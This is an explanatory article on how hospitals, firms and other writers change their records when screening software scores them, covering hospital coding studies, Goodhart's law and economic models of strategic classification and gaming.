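# How writing records for automated screening changes what gets recorded

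## What changes when software reads a record first

Hospitals, companies, job applicants and AI developers all write accounts that other people act on. A person used to read most of these accounts first, but now software often does. It sorts a hospital stay into a payment category, scores a résumé, counts negative words in a company filing, or grades a report that another AI system wrote. A person may read the account afterwards, or only if the software flags it, or never. Many writers know this, and some know in detail what the software detects. Researchers in medicine, finance, economics and computer science have studied whether people write differently as a result, and whether the change makes the accounts more complete or less true.

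A *record* is a written account of an event, a person, a firm or a system, made so that someone else can act on it. A *screener* is software that reads a record before or instead of a human and scores, sorts, pays or flags it. The *scoring rule* maps the contents of the record to the screener's result. A *recording shift* is a change in what people write down that does not come from a change in the thing they describe.

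### From the event to the decision

Suppose the event is that a hospital patient's kidneys begin to fail. A blood test shows a rising level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. A doctor writes a note, and a trained clerk called a coder translates it into standard diagnosis codes. The note and codes together form the record. Software converts the codes into a score, which for many hospitals is a diagnosis-related group, the category that sets the payment for the stay. The decision is the insurer's payment.

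The writer can affect the outcome at several points in this chain. The doctor decides whether to order the blood test, and so whether there is a result to record, then chooses which findings to mention and how firmly to state them. The coder chooses between closely related codes or sends the note back with a question. After seeing the score, the hospital may be able to correct the record and resubmit it. The writer usually can't change the scoring rule, but anyone who knows it can work backwards from the score they want to a record that produces it.

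A record often has several writers. *Caring for the patient, caring for the record*, an ethnography of office work in British general practice, describes a surgery where administrators summarised patients' notes. One of them had condensed a fourteen-page official protocol into a single page of instructions for the doctors. The percentage of notes summarised was a target under the scheme that rewards British practices for measured quality, so a target for the whole practice shaped the record through an administrator's instructions to doctors.

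A change in records is not a recording shift if the care itself changed. For example, if software sets higher payments for stays that involve a mechanical ventilator, doctors may respond by ventilating more patients. This can look identical to a recording shift to someone who sees only the records.

### Four forms of recording shift

Writing for software can change a record's format without changing its content. If a doctor moves "diabetes" from free text into a coded field, a human reader learns nothing new, but a screener that reads only coded fields will now find it.

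Writers can also add facts. In the British surgery, doctors were asked on the one-page sheet for the exact date each condition began, "not just the year".

Some people who write records leave facts out. In *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a study of Romanian hospital staff, a nurse recalled documenting a mix-up of sample labels as "identification nonconformity, recollection repeated". The nurse did not record who had switched the labels. Other staff avoided naming near misses at all.

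The last form is wording, including how certain the text sounds. A doctor with the same doubt about the same X-ray may write "possible pneumonia" or "pneumonia", but a scoring rule can treat the two as different diagnoses.

### Completeness and inflation

*Completeness* is a recording shift that adds true facts writers previously left out. *Inflation* is a shift that makes the record fuller or more favorable than the facts support. Inflation does not require a false statement. Every word of the nurse's note was true, but the note still made the ward look better than a full account would have.

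Both kinds of shift can raise the number of facts on record, which is why a rising count settles very little. The arithmetic is simple. Let N be the number of patients who really have a condition, s the share of them whose records carry the code, and p the share of coded patients who really have the condition. The number of codes is then

C = N × s / p

C can rise because more people are ill (N goes up), because coders miss fewer of them (completeness, s goes up), or because coders apply the code to people who do not have the condition (inflation, p goes down). Someone who sees only C cannot tell these causes apart. That requires an *external check*, which compares the record with evidence its writer did not produce, such as a laboratory result, a system log or an independent test.

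*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) compared discharge codes for organ failure with laboratory values, drug orders and ventilator logs at two large teaching hospitals in Boston. The study covered 191,695 stays between 2005 and 2013 in which a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign of suspected infection. For acute kidney failure, the benchmark was a creatinine level of at least 2.0 mg/dL that was also at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline.

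Codes for acute kidney failure rose from 2,857 in 2005 to 4,924 in 2013, while the number of patients who met the laboratory benchmark fell from 3,144 to 2,338. Coders caught 87.5% of the patients who met the benchmark in 2013, up from 59.3% in 2005. But the share of codes that went to such patients fell from 65.2% to 41.5%. These percentages imply that about 180 of the roughly 2,070 additional codes went to patients who met the benchmark, and the rest to patients who did not.

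Some of the remaining codes may be correct. Rhee and colleagues deliberately set a strict benchmark, one that would count as organ failure under almost any definition, and a patient just below it may well have had a milder kidney injury. But the laboratory data do show that the code came to be applied to milder cases, as the average rise in creatinine behind a kidney-failure code shrank from 1.99 to 1.49 mg/dL. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the reader takes the code to mean, and a payer who set the price when the code implied sicker patients has some reason to call it that.

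The lower threshold for coding also distorted mortality figures, because adding milder cases to a group lowers its death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. Hospital mortality fell from 17.9% to 14.7% among patients with any organ-failure code, but only from 14.1% to 13.8% among patients who met the clinical criteria.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. A number that is a good guide to something tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to change it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) reproduce Goodhart's original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which is that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it as a means of control, and they point out that several distinct failures go by this one name. The law is a warning and does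 not predict how large the damage will be. "Collapse" is also a crude description of the Boston codes, which got better at finding sick patients and worse at excluding the others over the same nine years.

### Clinic records before software

People shaped records for their expected readers long before software read them. The standard example comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with Egon Bittner at the psychiatric outpatient clinic of the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers went through 661 case files to learn how the clinic selected applicants for treatment, but failed to get the data they wanted. Garfinkel's 1967 chapter on "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records, published in German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), grew out of that failure.

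Much of the information the coders wanted was missing. The files gave the patient's sex in almost every case and age in 91%, but occupation in only 39% and education in 35%. The coders could read directly from fewer than one file in ten whether staff had planned or improvised the meeting that decided on admission. These gaps persisted and were similar across clinics, so carelessness was a poor explanation.

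Garfinkel proposed a different explanation. The researchers were reading the files as *actuarial* records, like a ledger of instalment payments, which any trained stranger can read in the same way and quickly check for gaps. Clinic staff kept them as *contractual* records. They collected documents in case somebody, perhaps a court or a supervisor, later asked whether the clinic had treated a patient properly and a colleague had to assemble a defensible account from them. A patchy file was good enough for that purpose because the reader would be an insider who already knew the people involved, the clinic's routines and how its staff wrote. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on the same chapter to argue that people judge an organisation's records adequate only against the background knowledge that its members share.

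Two further observations in the chapter bear directly on scoring rules. First, a form offers categories but also shows staff what counts as a proper report. A conscientious clinician may know that both answers to a yes-or-no question misrepresent the case, but tick one anyway to be helpful, and so distort the record. Second, where official reporting duties clashed with the rest of their work, staff had reason to develop informal practices that kept management conveniently misinformed.

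Garfinkel's account is an interpretation of one clinic, with no comparison clinic whose staff expected a different reader, so the chapter cannot measure how much the expected reader mattered. It does explain a pattern that simple neglect does not, and the pattern has lasted. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes an AI system that retrieves information from real hospital records. Basic fields, such as who wrote a document and which hospital stay it belonged to, were missing or too sparse to use. Clinicians worked around the gaps using institutional knowledge that the AI system lacked. The developers suspect, but did not test, that hospitals built their data systems around billing rather than a coherent clinical picture.

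### Stakes, rules and machines

When software starts screening records, three things often change together. More may depend on the record, the writer may learn the scoring rule, and a machine replaces a person as the reader. Studies do not always separate the effects of these changes.

High stakes alone can change what people record. The Romanian staff had no scoring rule to aim at, but they left out names and near misses because they expected later scrutiny and feared that an admission of error would count against them legally.

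A new human reader can also change what gets recorded. Many health systems now let patients read their own notes online, and in studies reviewed in *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, clinicians reported writing more guardedly to avoid alarming patients or sounding judgmental. The size of the effect is uncertain. *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* cites a survey of 116 primary care doctors. Before patients gained access, 67% expected to be less candid; a year after, the figure was 49%. Both figures come from doctors' own reports, and the survey didn't compare their notes.

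A known scoring rule tells the writer which specific changes will improve the score. For example, a list of negative finance words that researchers published in 2011 let companies see which words an investor's software was likely to count. Writers would have much the same incentive to tailor a record to a human examiner's published checklist.

Any remaining effects come from the reader being a machine. A program may miss what a colleague would infer, which gives writers an honest reason to spell things out. It may also miss an exaggeration that a colleague would catch. Writers may also feel differently about misleading software than about misleading a person. To attribute any of these effects to the machine, a study has to hold the stakes and the rule fixed and vary only whether writers believe a person or a program will read the record. Real events rarely allow this comparison, because an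 organisation that buys screening software usually changes its rules at the same time.

### How researchers look for cause

Much of the evidence from real institutions relies on *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose that from 2023 an insurer's software pays northern hospitals extra for every stay whose record mentions malnutrition, while nothing changes for southern hospitals. The invented figures below are mentions per 100 stays.

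| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| South | 11 | 12 | 15 |

Between 2022 and 2023, mentions rose by 8 per 100 stays in the north. They rose by 3 in the south, which had no new payment, perhaps because doctors everywhere had become more attentive to diet. The difference of 5 mentions per 100 stays is the estimated effect of the payment.

The estimate is correct only if the north would also have risen by 3 without the payment. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*, and nobody can observe it directly because the north did get the payment. Researchers can, however, run *placebo tests*, which repeat the calculation where the true answer should be zero. One version pretends that the payment began a year early, which gives (10 − 9) − (12 − 11) = 0, a reassuring result. If the north had risen from 6 to 10 in that year, the placebo estimate would have been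 3, and much of the 5 would look like an older trend. Another version uses an outcome that earns no payment, such as mentions of broken wrists. If those also jumped in the north, something other than the malnutrition payment was probably affecting the records.

Checking whether groups followed parallel trends before a change has become common practice, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains. But *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) stresses that parallel trends beforehand are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold afterwards. Relying on the earlier trends therefore takes a further assumption. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) proposes that if the groups diverged by less than a preset limit before the change, they would not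 have diverged by more after it. That may be reasonable for two sets of hospitals in years when little else changed, but it is less reasonable if the north got its new payment because its records were already drifting.

Even a flawless estimate of 5 leaves open whether the extra mentions are true. For that somebody has to weigh the patients.

A before-and-after series with no comparison group is weaker evidence still, though it can be suggestive. *Rising rates of sepsis in England* (Allen, Bechman and colleagues, 2025) found that hospital admissions coded as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more than doubled in 2017, when new national guidance changed how hospitals coded it. These admissions fell by 22% in 2018, after revised guidance acknowledged probable over-reporting and gave coders more discretion. Sepsis deaths in England and Wales showed no comparable jump. A new clinical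 definition from 2016 may explain part of the rise, but it does not easily explain the drop in 2018.

Natural experiments of this sort, with or without a comparison group, involve real writers with real money or reputations at risk, but stakes, rules and readers tend to change together. Field observation, such as Garfinkel's study of the clinic's files or the Boston comparison of codes with blood tests, can reveal practices that no theorist thought to model. With an external check, it can also separate completeness from inflation, but it cannot show what the same people would have written for another reader. Formal models of writers who know how they will be scored derive what a writer with given aims and costs would do. They show which conditions favour honest detail over exaggeration, but not how large those costs are in an actual hospital.

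Randomised experiments are the best way to separate the three causes. A researcher can tell a randomly chosen half of the writers that software will read their text and tell the other half that a person will, while keeping the reward and the scoring rule the same. Any systematic difference between the groups then comes from what they believed about the reader. However, these experiments are usually less realistic. A volunteer who writes a job application for a small fee risks nothing by exaggerating and gains little by studying the scoring rule, whereas a hospital's billing department has years to learn how its records are scored.

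## Models of writers who know how they will be scored

A billing department that has studied how software scores its records can weigh what a change to a record would gain against what it would cost. Computer scientists and economists have built mathematical models of this calculation. In the simplest model, all writers face the same costs and the screener can correct for their changes almost perfectly, but this correction fails when writers' costs differ.

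### A published rule and a price for every change

Computer scientists call the basic model *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. The screener first publishes a rule that accepts some records and rejects others. The writer then sees the rule and may change the record's features, with an effort that depends on the original features and the altered ones. The screener wants each decision to match what the original features deserved. The writer wants to be accepted with little effort, so they leave the record alone if it would already pass. Otherwise they make the easiest change that would pass, provided that passing is worth the effort.

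The paper opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if an admissions office relied on this, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Buying books breaks no rule, and the model applies even when nobody lies.

Suppose that software scores written reports from 0 to 100, and that writers whose honest report would score at least 60 deserve to pass. Passing is worth 10 units of effort to the writer, and each added point takes 1 unit. If the pass mark is 60, a writer with an honest score of 50 breaks even by raising it to 60. Assume that writers who break even make the change. Then everyone with an honest score of at least 50 passes, and no report scores between 50 and 59, because writers in that range have raised their scores to 60.

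The screener can undo this by moving the pass mark to 70. A writer with an honest score of 60 will now add 10 points to reach 70, while a writer at 59 would have to add 11 and gives up. The writers who pass are exactly those whose honest score was at least 60.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a shifted threshold of this kind is the best possible rule for a class of costs they call *separable*. Costs are separable if each possible record has its own cost, however the writer arrived at it, and moving to a more costly record costs the difference. Books fit this description, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues showed that without it, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a very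 large family of problems thought to be hard turns out to be easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for finding a rule that is only locally optimal.

Even where the shifted mark leads to correct decisions, the records are inflated. Every report with an honest score between 60 and 69 now scores 70. Their writers have spent effort on padding just to get the pass they already deserved, and anyone who uses the scores for another purpose, such as comparing one year with the next, will see an improvement that never happened.

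### When some writers can add points more cheaply

Now suppose that some writers pay only 0.5 per point, perhaps because they employ a specialist. For 10, they can add 20 points to their score instead of 10. The lowest honest score that passes is the pass mark minus the number of points a writer can afford to add.

| Pass mark | Lowest honest score that passes, at 1 per point | Lowest honest score that passes, at 0.5 per point |
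|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 80 | 70 | 60 |

No single pass mark correctly sorts both ordinary writers and writers who can raise their scores more easily. A mark of 70 lets the second group pass with honest scores as low as 50. A mark of 80 sorts that group correctly but fails ordinary writers with honest scores from 60 to 69, who should pass. A separate mark for each group would solve the problem, but the screener usually doesn't know which group a writer belongs to. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a screener that knows neither the writers' true features nor how hard it is for them to change what they report, and has to adjust its rule as it observes their responses.

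Raising the passing mark also burdens some writers more than others. Suppose two writers would each score 65 by writing honestly, but the second needs half as much effort to gain each extra point. When the mark is 60, both pass without extra effort. When it is 70, the first needs 5 units of effort and the second 2.5. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows more generally that when an institution makes its rule more robust to gaming, the gap between the effort required of disadvantaged and advantaged groups grows.

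### Muddled information

In the table, a report that scores 70 could come from a writer with an honest score of 60 or from one with an honest score of 50 who can raise it more easily. The score therefore mixes quality with skill at raising scores. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this mixture in general. Each writer in the model has a *natural action*, what the writer would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and a *gaming ability*, how easily the writer can go beyond it. The main result is that as the stakes rise, or as the score becomes easier to manipulate, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

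The algebra is simplest in their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). Let q be a writer's natural score, g the writer's gaming ability, w the weight that the decision puts on the score, and m a number that says how easy the score is to manipulate in general. Each added point earns the writer w. If adding d points costs d²/(2mg), the next point costs d/(mg), and the writer keeps adding until that equals w. The observed score is then

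score = q + m × w × g

Suppose m is 1 and one hospital has a natural score of 70 and a gaming ability of 5, while another has a natural score of 60 and a gaming ability of 20. If payment depends fully on the score (w = 1), they report 75 and 80, so the worse hospital ranks higher. If the weight is halved (w = 0.5), they report 72.5 and 70, which puts them in the right order.

Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which quality and gaming ability vary equally across writers and are unrelated to each other. A screener that fits its rule to records written before anyone had a reason to game them will choose a weight of 1. If the screener refits the rule each time writers respond, the weight settles at about 0.68. The most accurate rule has a lower weight, about 0.59. The last two columns below are calculated from their formulas and assume the screener corrects for the average amount of gaming.

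| Rule | Weight on the score | Share of the variation in scores that reflects quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Refitted until it settles | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Most accurate | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

A screener that ignored the records and gave everyone the same average score would also have an error of 1.00, so in this example the rule that ignores gaming makes the records worthless. Most of the recovery comes from refitting. The last step to 0.59 gains little here, though it gains a lot in other cases. It is also hard to sustain, because the records produced under a weight of 0.59 would justify a weight of about 0.74, and if the screener raises the weight that far, the gaming returns.

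The loss of information occurs only if writers differ in gaming ability. If they all have the same ability, every score rises by the same amount and the screener can subtract it. The loss also disappears if better writers always find it easier to raise their scores, because a higher score then still means a better writer. This has been a standard assumption in economic models of signalling since Michael Spence's work in 1973. A scale with a maximum can cause a separate loss, because writers of different quality may all receive the top score.

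The advice to flatten the rule also assumes that the reader cares about quality and not about gaming ability, g. Frankel and Kartik show that the advice reverses if the reader cares enough about g. An employer hiring someone to write grant applications might care that much, but it is hard to see why an insurer would want to know which hospital has the best coders.

*Muddled Information* shows that revealing the same actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who already relied on them. A diagnosis code that only researchers used may become less useful to them once an insurer starts basing payments on it, even if the researchers keep using it the same way.

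### Effort that moves to the measured task

In the models so far, writers choose only how much to add. Writers usually have other work too, and time spent on the score is taken from that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression in favour of the basic skills tested.

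In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor does not mind a certain amount of work and will divide it between the two tasks as the homeowner asks, provided that neither pays extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract of the kind they consider is then a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus, however small, would lead the contractor to put all of their effort into finishing on time.

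The same logic applies to a doctor with ten minutes to write a discharge note. Suppose the note's value to the next doctor is the number of minutes spent explaining the case multiplied by the number spent on coded fields. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the hospital pays by the coded field and the doctor cares only about the payment, the doctor spends all ten minutes on coded fields, and the note's value to the next doctor falls to 0 × 10 = 0, even though it contains more data that the software can read.

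The complete collapse depends on an extreme assumption that a minute on one task is a perfect substitute for a minute on the other, and that pay is the only reason to prefer either. Real doctors also have professional pride and fear lawsuits. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula, the effect is milder and depends on how the tasks interact. Rewarding the measured task does more harm the more the two compete for the same effort, but it can help if doing one makes the other easier. For example, a doctor who looks up when an illness began to fill in a coded field can also use that information in the explanation.

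### Gaming and real improvement

A writer who knows the scoring rule may respond by looking up a missing fact or ordering a test that the patient needed. Strategic classification models are therefore too pessimistic for records, as is Frankel and Kartik's work, because they treat every response to the rule as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can lead people to choose the effort that the evaluator wants.

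In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 3 points to the one score it affects. If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to it and an hour of study adds 2. If the grade is the average of the two scores, an hour of study still adds 2 points but an hour of either kind of dishonesty adds only 1.5, so a student who wants the best grade will study.

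The average no longer makes studying the best option if dishonesty becomes more productive. If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, a student can match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise both scores further. No choice of weights will change this, because the student can always do better on both measures by cheating and copying instead of studying.

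Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, among rules that never penalise a higher score, one that produces the intended effort exists if and only if people cannot convert that effort into other effort that scores better. If any such rule works, a simple weighted sum of the measured features also works, so a more elaborate formula does not help when all the features are easy to fake.

If a hospital's payment depends only on the diagnosis code, typing the code is an easier way to get paid than establishing the diagnosis. If payment also depends on a laboratory result that the coder cannot edit, testing the patient raises both features instead of just the one that typing raises. This removes the easiest route to payment but does not guarantee an accurate record, since a hospital may start ordering tests that patients do not need.

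### A model fitted on older records

Many scoring rules are statistical models fitted to records written before the rules existed. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) examines what happens when such a model scores records whose writers know about it.

The fitted model multiplies each of a record's features by a slope and adds the results. Suppose a writer maximizes the score minus half the square of each change to a feature. The writer will then change each feature by an amount equal to its slope, which raises the score by the slope squared. With slopes of 3 and 1, the score rises by 9 + 1 = 10, and nine tenths of the increase comes from one feature. With slopes of 2 and 2, it rises by only 8. Hennessy and Goodhart prove the general version, in which the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. A model that relies heavily on one strong predictor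 is therefore especially vulnerable to inflated scores.

Standard testing does not reveal the problem. Analysts usually check a model by *cross-validation*, in which they hide part of the old data, fit the model to the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden part. Nobody had manipulated any of the old data, so the model does well in the test and goes wrong only after people start to use it.

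The size and form of the bias depend on the cost of changing a reported figure. If that cost depends on the percentage change, shifting revenue by $1 million costs less for a company with revenue of $1 billion than for one with revenue of $5 million. Hennessy and Goodhart find that in that case the usual statistical penalties on large slopes are the wrong correction. They also give a fitting method that withstands manipulation if the analyst knows the costs.

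This kind of bias does less damage than muddling. When all writers face the same costs, as in the example with slopes of 3 and 1, every score rises by 10, and a screener that knows this can subtract the 10. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about an earlier version of the paper, which is mostly about manipulation that loses no information once the screener accounts for it.

### How well the assumptions hold

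These models mostly assume that writers know the rule. Secrecy is a weaker defence than it looks because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Partial knowledge can also cause honest writers to fail. If the screener in the first example moves the pass mark to 70 and half the writers never hear how the scoring works, the uninformed writers with honest scores between 60 and 69 will hand in honest reports and fail. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* cites a similar argument that a rule built for perfectly calculating writers is too strict because real people cannot respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who may not fully understand the rule, or which of their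 actions affect which features. The assumption that writers know the rule probably fits a hospital chain with a billing department much better than it fits a person applying for a first job.

The second assumption is that the screener's estimate of writers' costs stays roughly right. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, about half of them spam. They deliberately gave their method the wrong costs, and it still classified the reviews better than a standard method that ignored gaming, even when there was little gaming. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing them, and they describe their cost values as rather arbitrary.

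A large fall in the effort needed to gain a point is a more serious problem than a moderate error. If writing software halves that effort from 1 to 0.5, the correct pass mark in the first example rises from 70 to 80, and a screener that stays at 70 will pass everyone at 50 or above. The effect on muddling depends on whom the tool helps. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a tool that makes everyone proportionally better at gaming muddles the scores further. A tool that mainly helps weak writers catch up with skilled ones makes gaming ability more equal, so scores could become both more inflated and more informative.

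The third assumption, that lying costs no less than improving, matters most in determining whether a change in recording makes records more complete or inflates them. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result makes it a condition to check. Suppose that finding and documenting a true diagnosis costs a hospital 2, while typing a false one costs 0.1 and carries a penalty of 20 if an auditor catches it. At a 5% chance of detection, the false code costs 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.1 on average, less than the true one. At 10% it costs 2.1, slightly more than the true one. Reluctance to lie also deters false coding, but it varies between people. Scrupulous writers have low gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's sense, so a rule that rewards the muddled score penalises them for it.

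The models also implicitly assume that the record people would have written without incentives is accurate. Strategic classification judges decisions against the original features, and Frankel and Kartik's screener wants to recover the natural action. But many records written without incentives are inaccurate, such as those in which Boston's coders missed kidney failures. When a record has gaps like these, a writer who responds to the rule can make it more accurate.

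### Predictions that data can test

If these models are right, the features that change most will be those that carry a large weight and are easy to change. In Hardt and colleagues' spam data, the number of words in a message is much easier to alter than the number of followers, so if a filter used both, message length should change first. A feature should start to change when writers learn its weight. Similar features that the rule doesn't use should stay the same, or decline if writers shift effort from them to the scored ones. Where a rule has a cut-off, there should be unusually many scores just above it and unusually few just below.

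The models also predict who will respond. Under a pass mark, writers who are close enough to reach it change their records, while those far below it or already above it have no reason to. Under a rule that rewards every point, the largest changes should come from writers who have the most at stake and can change their records most easily, such as large organisations with specialist staff. If their skill at this is unrelated to quality, scores should agree less with an external check as the stakes rise, whereas the ranking of writers would stay the same if every score shifted by the same amount.

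Whether writers add or omit information should depend on what the rule counts and how easily someone could catch them. A rule that pays for each recorded diagnosis encourages additions, while one that deducts for unfavourable items encourages omission, which usually takes little effort and leaves no false statement for an auditor to find. Consistent with this, Cao, Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (2020) that companies that expect software to read their filings avoid words it is likely to count as negative. The same writer may well do both, adding to fields that improve the result and leaving out items that worsen it. Omission should become less attractive where the screener treats a blank as a bad sign or can fill it from another source.

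A change in how records are written should help readers when the earlier records had gaps, when true facts are easier to add than false ones, and when filling in the rewarded fields does not take time from something readers need more. Changes of format are the simplest case, and Cao and colleagues describe filings that are easier for machines to process as innocuous or even welcome. Changes of content should help if records capture more of the true cases without a larger share of false ones. Where both increase, as in Boston, the value of the change depends on whether missed cases or false ones harm readers more.

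## Hospital coding when payment rules change

Hospital payment is the most thorough field test of these models. The rules are public, a large part of a hospital's income depends on them, and governments change them on known dates, so researchers can check whether coding changes when payments do. It usually does, but the response ranges from large to barely detectable. Most of these studies use billing data, from which researchers can rarely tell whether the extra codes are accurate.

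### From diagnosis codes to a payment

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, has paid hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG) since 1983. *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) describes how the system worked in 2008. After a patient went home, the hospital submitted up to ten diagnosis codes and six procedure codes. Software then chose a base group, such as "heart failure and shock", from the main diagnosis or, if the patient had surgery, the main procedure.

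The software then compared the patient's other diagnoses with two official lists. One contained complications and comorbidities (CCs), which are additional conditions that make a stay more expensive to treat. The other contained major ones (MCCs). The most serious match determined the exact DRG within the base group. Each DRG has a weight that reflects the average cost of treating its patients, and the hospital receives

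payment = base rate × weight

In 2008 the base rate ranged from $2,807 to $8,218, depending mostly on local costs. The table uses that year's real weights for a patient admitted with poorly controlled diabetes, and assumes a base rate of $5,000.

| Other diagnosis on the claim | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None on either list | 0.67 | $3,350 |
| Kidney stones (a CC) | 0.80 | $4,000 |
| End-stage kidney disease (an MCC) | 1.09 | $5,450 |

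A single line on the claim can therefore raise the payment by $2,100, or 63%. A second major complication adds nothing, because the software checks only whether the claim contains at least one. The value of a code also depends on the base group. For coronary bypass surgery, only a major complication raised the weight, from 4.92 to 6.45, so coding kidney stones earned the hospital nothing extra. Coders have a strong reason to look for the first qualifying diagnosis in each stay, but little reason to look for more after that.

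The physician Donald Simborg warned about this incentive in 1981, two years before Medicare adopted the system, and called the result "DRG creep". Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen (2016), in *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system*, quote his definition, "a deliberate and systematic shift in a hospital's reported case mix" meant to increase payment. They also quote the Norwegian health authority, which used the same term for more complete coding. "Upcoding" is also ambiguous, since some researchers use it only for false codes and others for any rise in coded severity.

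### The 1988 Medicare reform

Until 1988, many DRGs came in pairs, with one group paid more than the other. Patients aged 70 or over went into the better-paid group automatically, while those aged 65 to 69 needed a coded complication. The reform removed the age criterion, so all patients needed a coded complication to be placed in the better-paid group.

This changed the prices of the two groups even though the patients and their treatment were the same. In an invented example, half the patients in the upper group have complications and cost $10,000 each. The other half are there only because they are over 69 and cost $6,000 each, so the average is $8,000. When the second half moves to the lower group, the upper group's average rises to $10,000, and its weight rises to match. The size of the change varied from pair to pair, which gave researchers something close to an experiment.

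*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studied a Medicare payment reform that produced large price changes for 43% of admissions. Recorded complications among patients aged 70 and over rose faster in the pairs of codes where the reward for recording them had grown most, which would not be expected if codes reflected only how ill patients were. Dafny estimated that hospitals earned an extra $330 million to $425 million a year by moving patients into codes whose price had gone up, and found that for-profit hospitals responded particularly strongly.

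Dafny also checked whether hospitals had started treating these patients more intensively. Except in elective diagnoses, there was little evidence of higher costs, longer stays, more operations or more days in intensive care. Hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses either. A change in care is therefore unlikely to explain most of the extra codes.

More complete recording remains a possible explanation. Before 1988, a coder had no financial reason to record a complication for a 75-year-old, whose age was enough to secure the higher payment, so the older records probably left out some complications for these patients. After the reform, recording real complications raised payments most in the same pairs of diagnosis groups where inventing them did, so comparing pairs can't distinguish honest coding from dishonest coding.

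Dafny's study shows that hospitals responded to payment under a rule they knew. It does not isolate the effect of having software read the records, because software applied the rule both before and after 1988. The later American, Norwegian, French and Indonesian evidence has the same limit, since in each case the prices or the rules changed but the kind of reader did not.

### Norway, France and Indonesia

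Norway's hospitals are mostly public, and between 1999 and 2008 only 40% to 60% of their funding depended on DRGs. Hospitals kept any extra income, but no shareholder profited. Anthun and colleagues examined 3.18 million stays at 26 hospitals, in 76 pairs of DRGs where an extra diagnosis moved the patient from an "uncomplicated" group to a better-paid "complicated" one. They measured the price gap between the two groups in DRG points, where one point is roughly the cost of treating an average patient.

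Between pairs, a price gap one point wider was associated with a complicated share 14.2 percentage points higher. But when the gap within a pair widened by one point from one year to another, the complicated share rose by only 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 1.8). The second comparison is the better guide to how hospitals respond to prices, because it follows the same illness in the same hospitals. In the first, pairs with wide gaps may involve illnesses in which complications are both common and expensive.

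In records of about 11 million Norwegian hospital stays from 1999 to 2012, the share of paired cases coded as complicated rose from 27.9% to a peak of 44.0% in 2006, then settled at about 42%. The link between price and coding weakened after adjustment for age, length of stay and similar factors. For 2008 to 2012, it disappeared after further adjustment for readmissions and deaths. Hospitals may have learned the new system over a few years and then had little left to gain. Norway has no comparable figures from before DRG payment began in 1997, so it is hard to tell how much of the early rise came from learning and how much from sicker patients.

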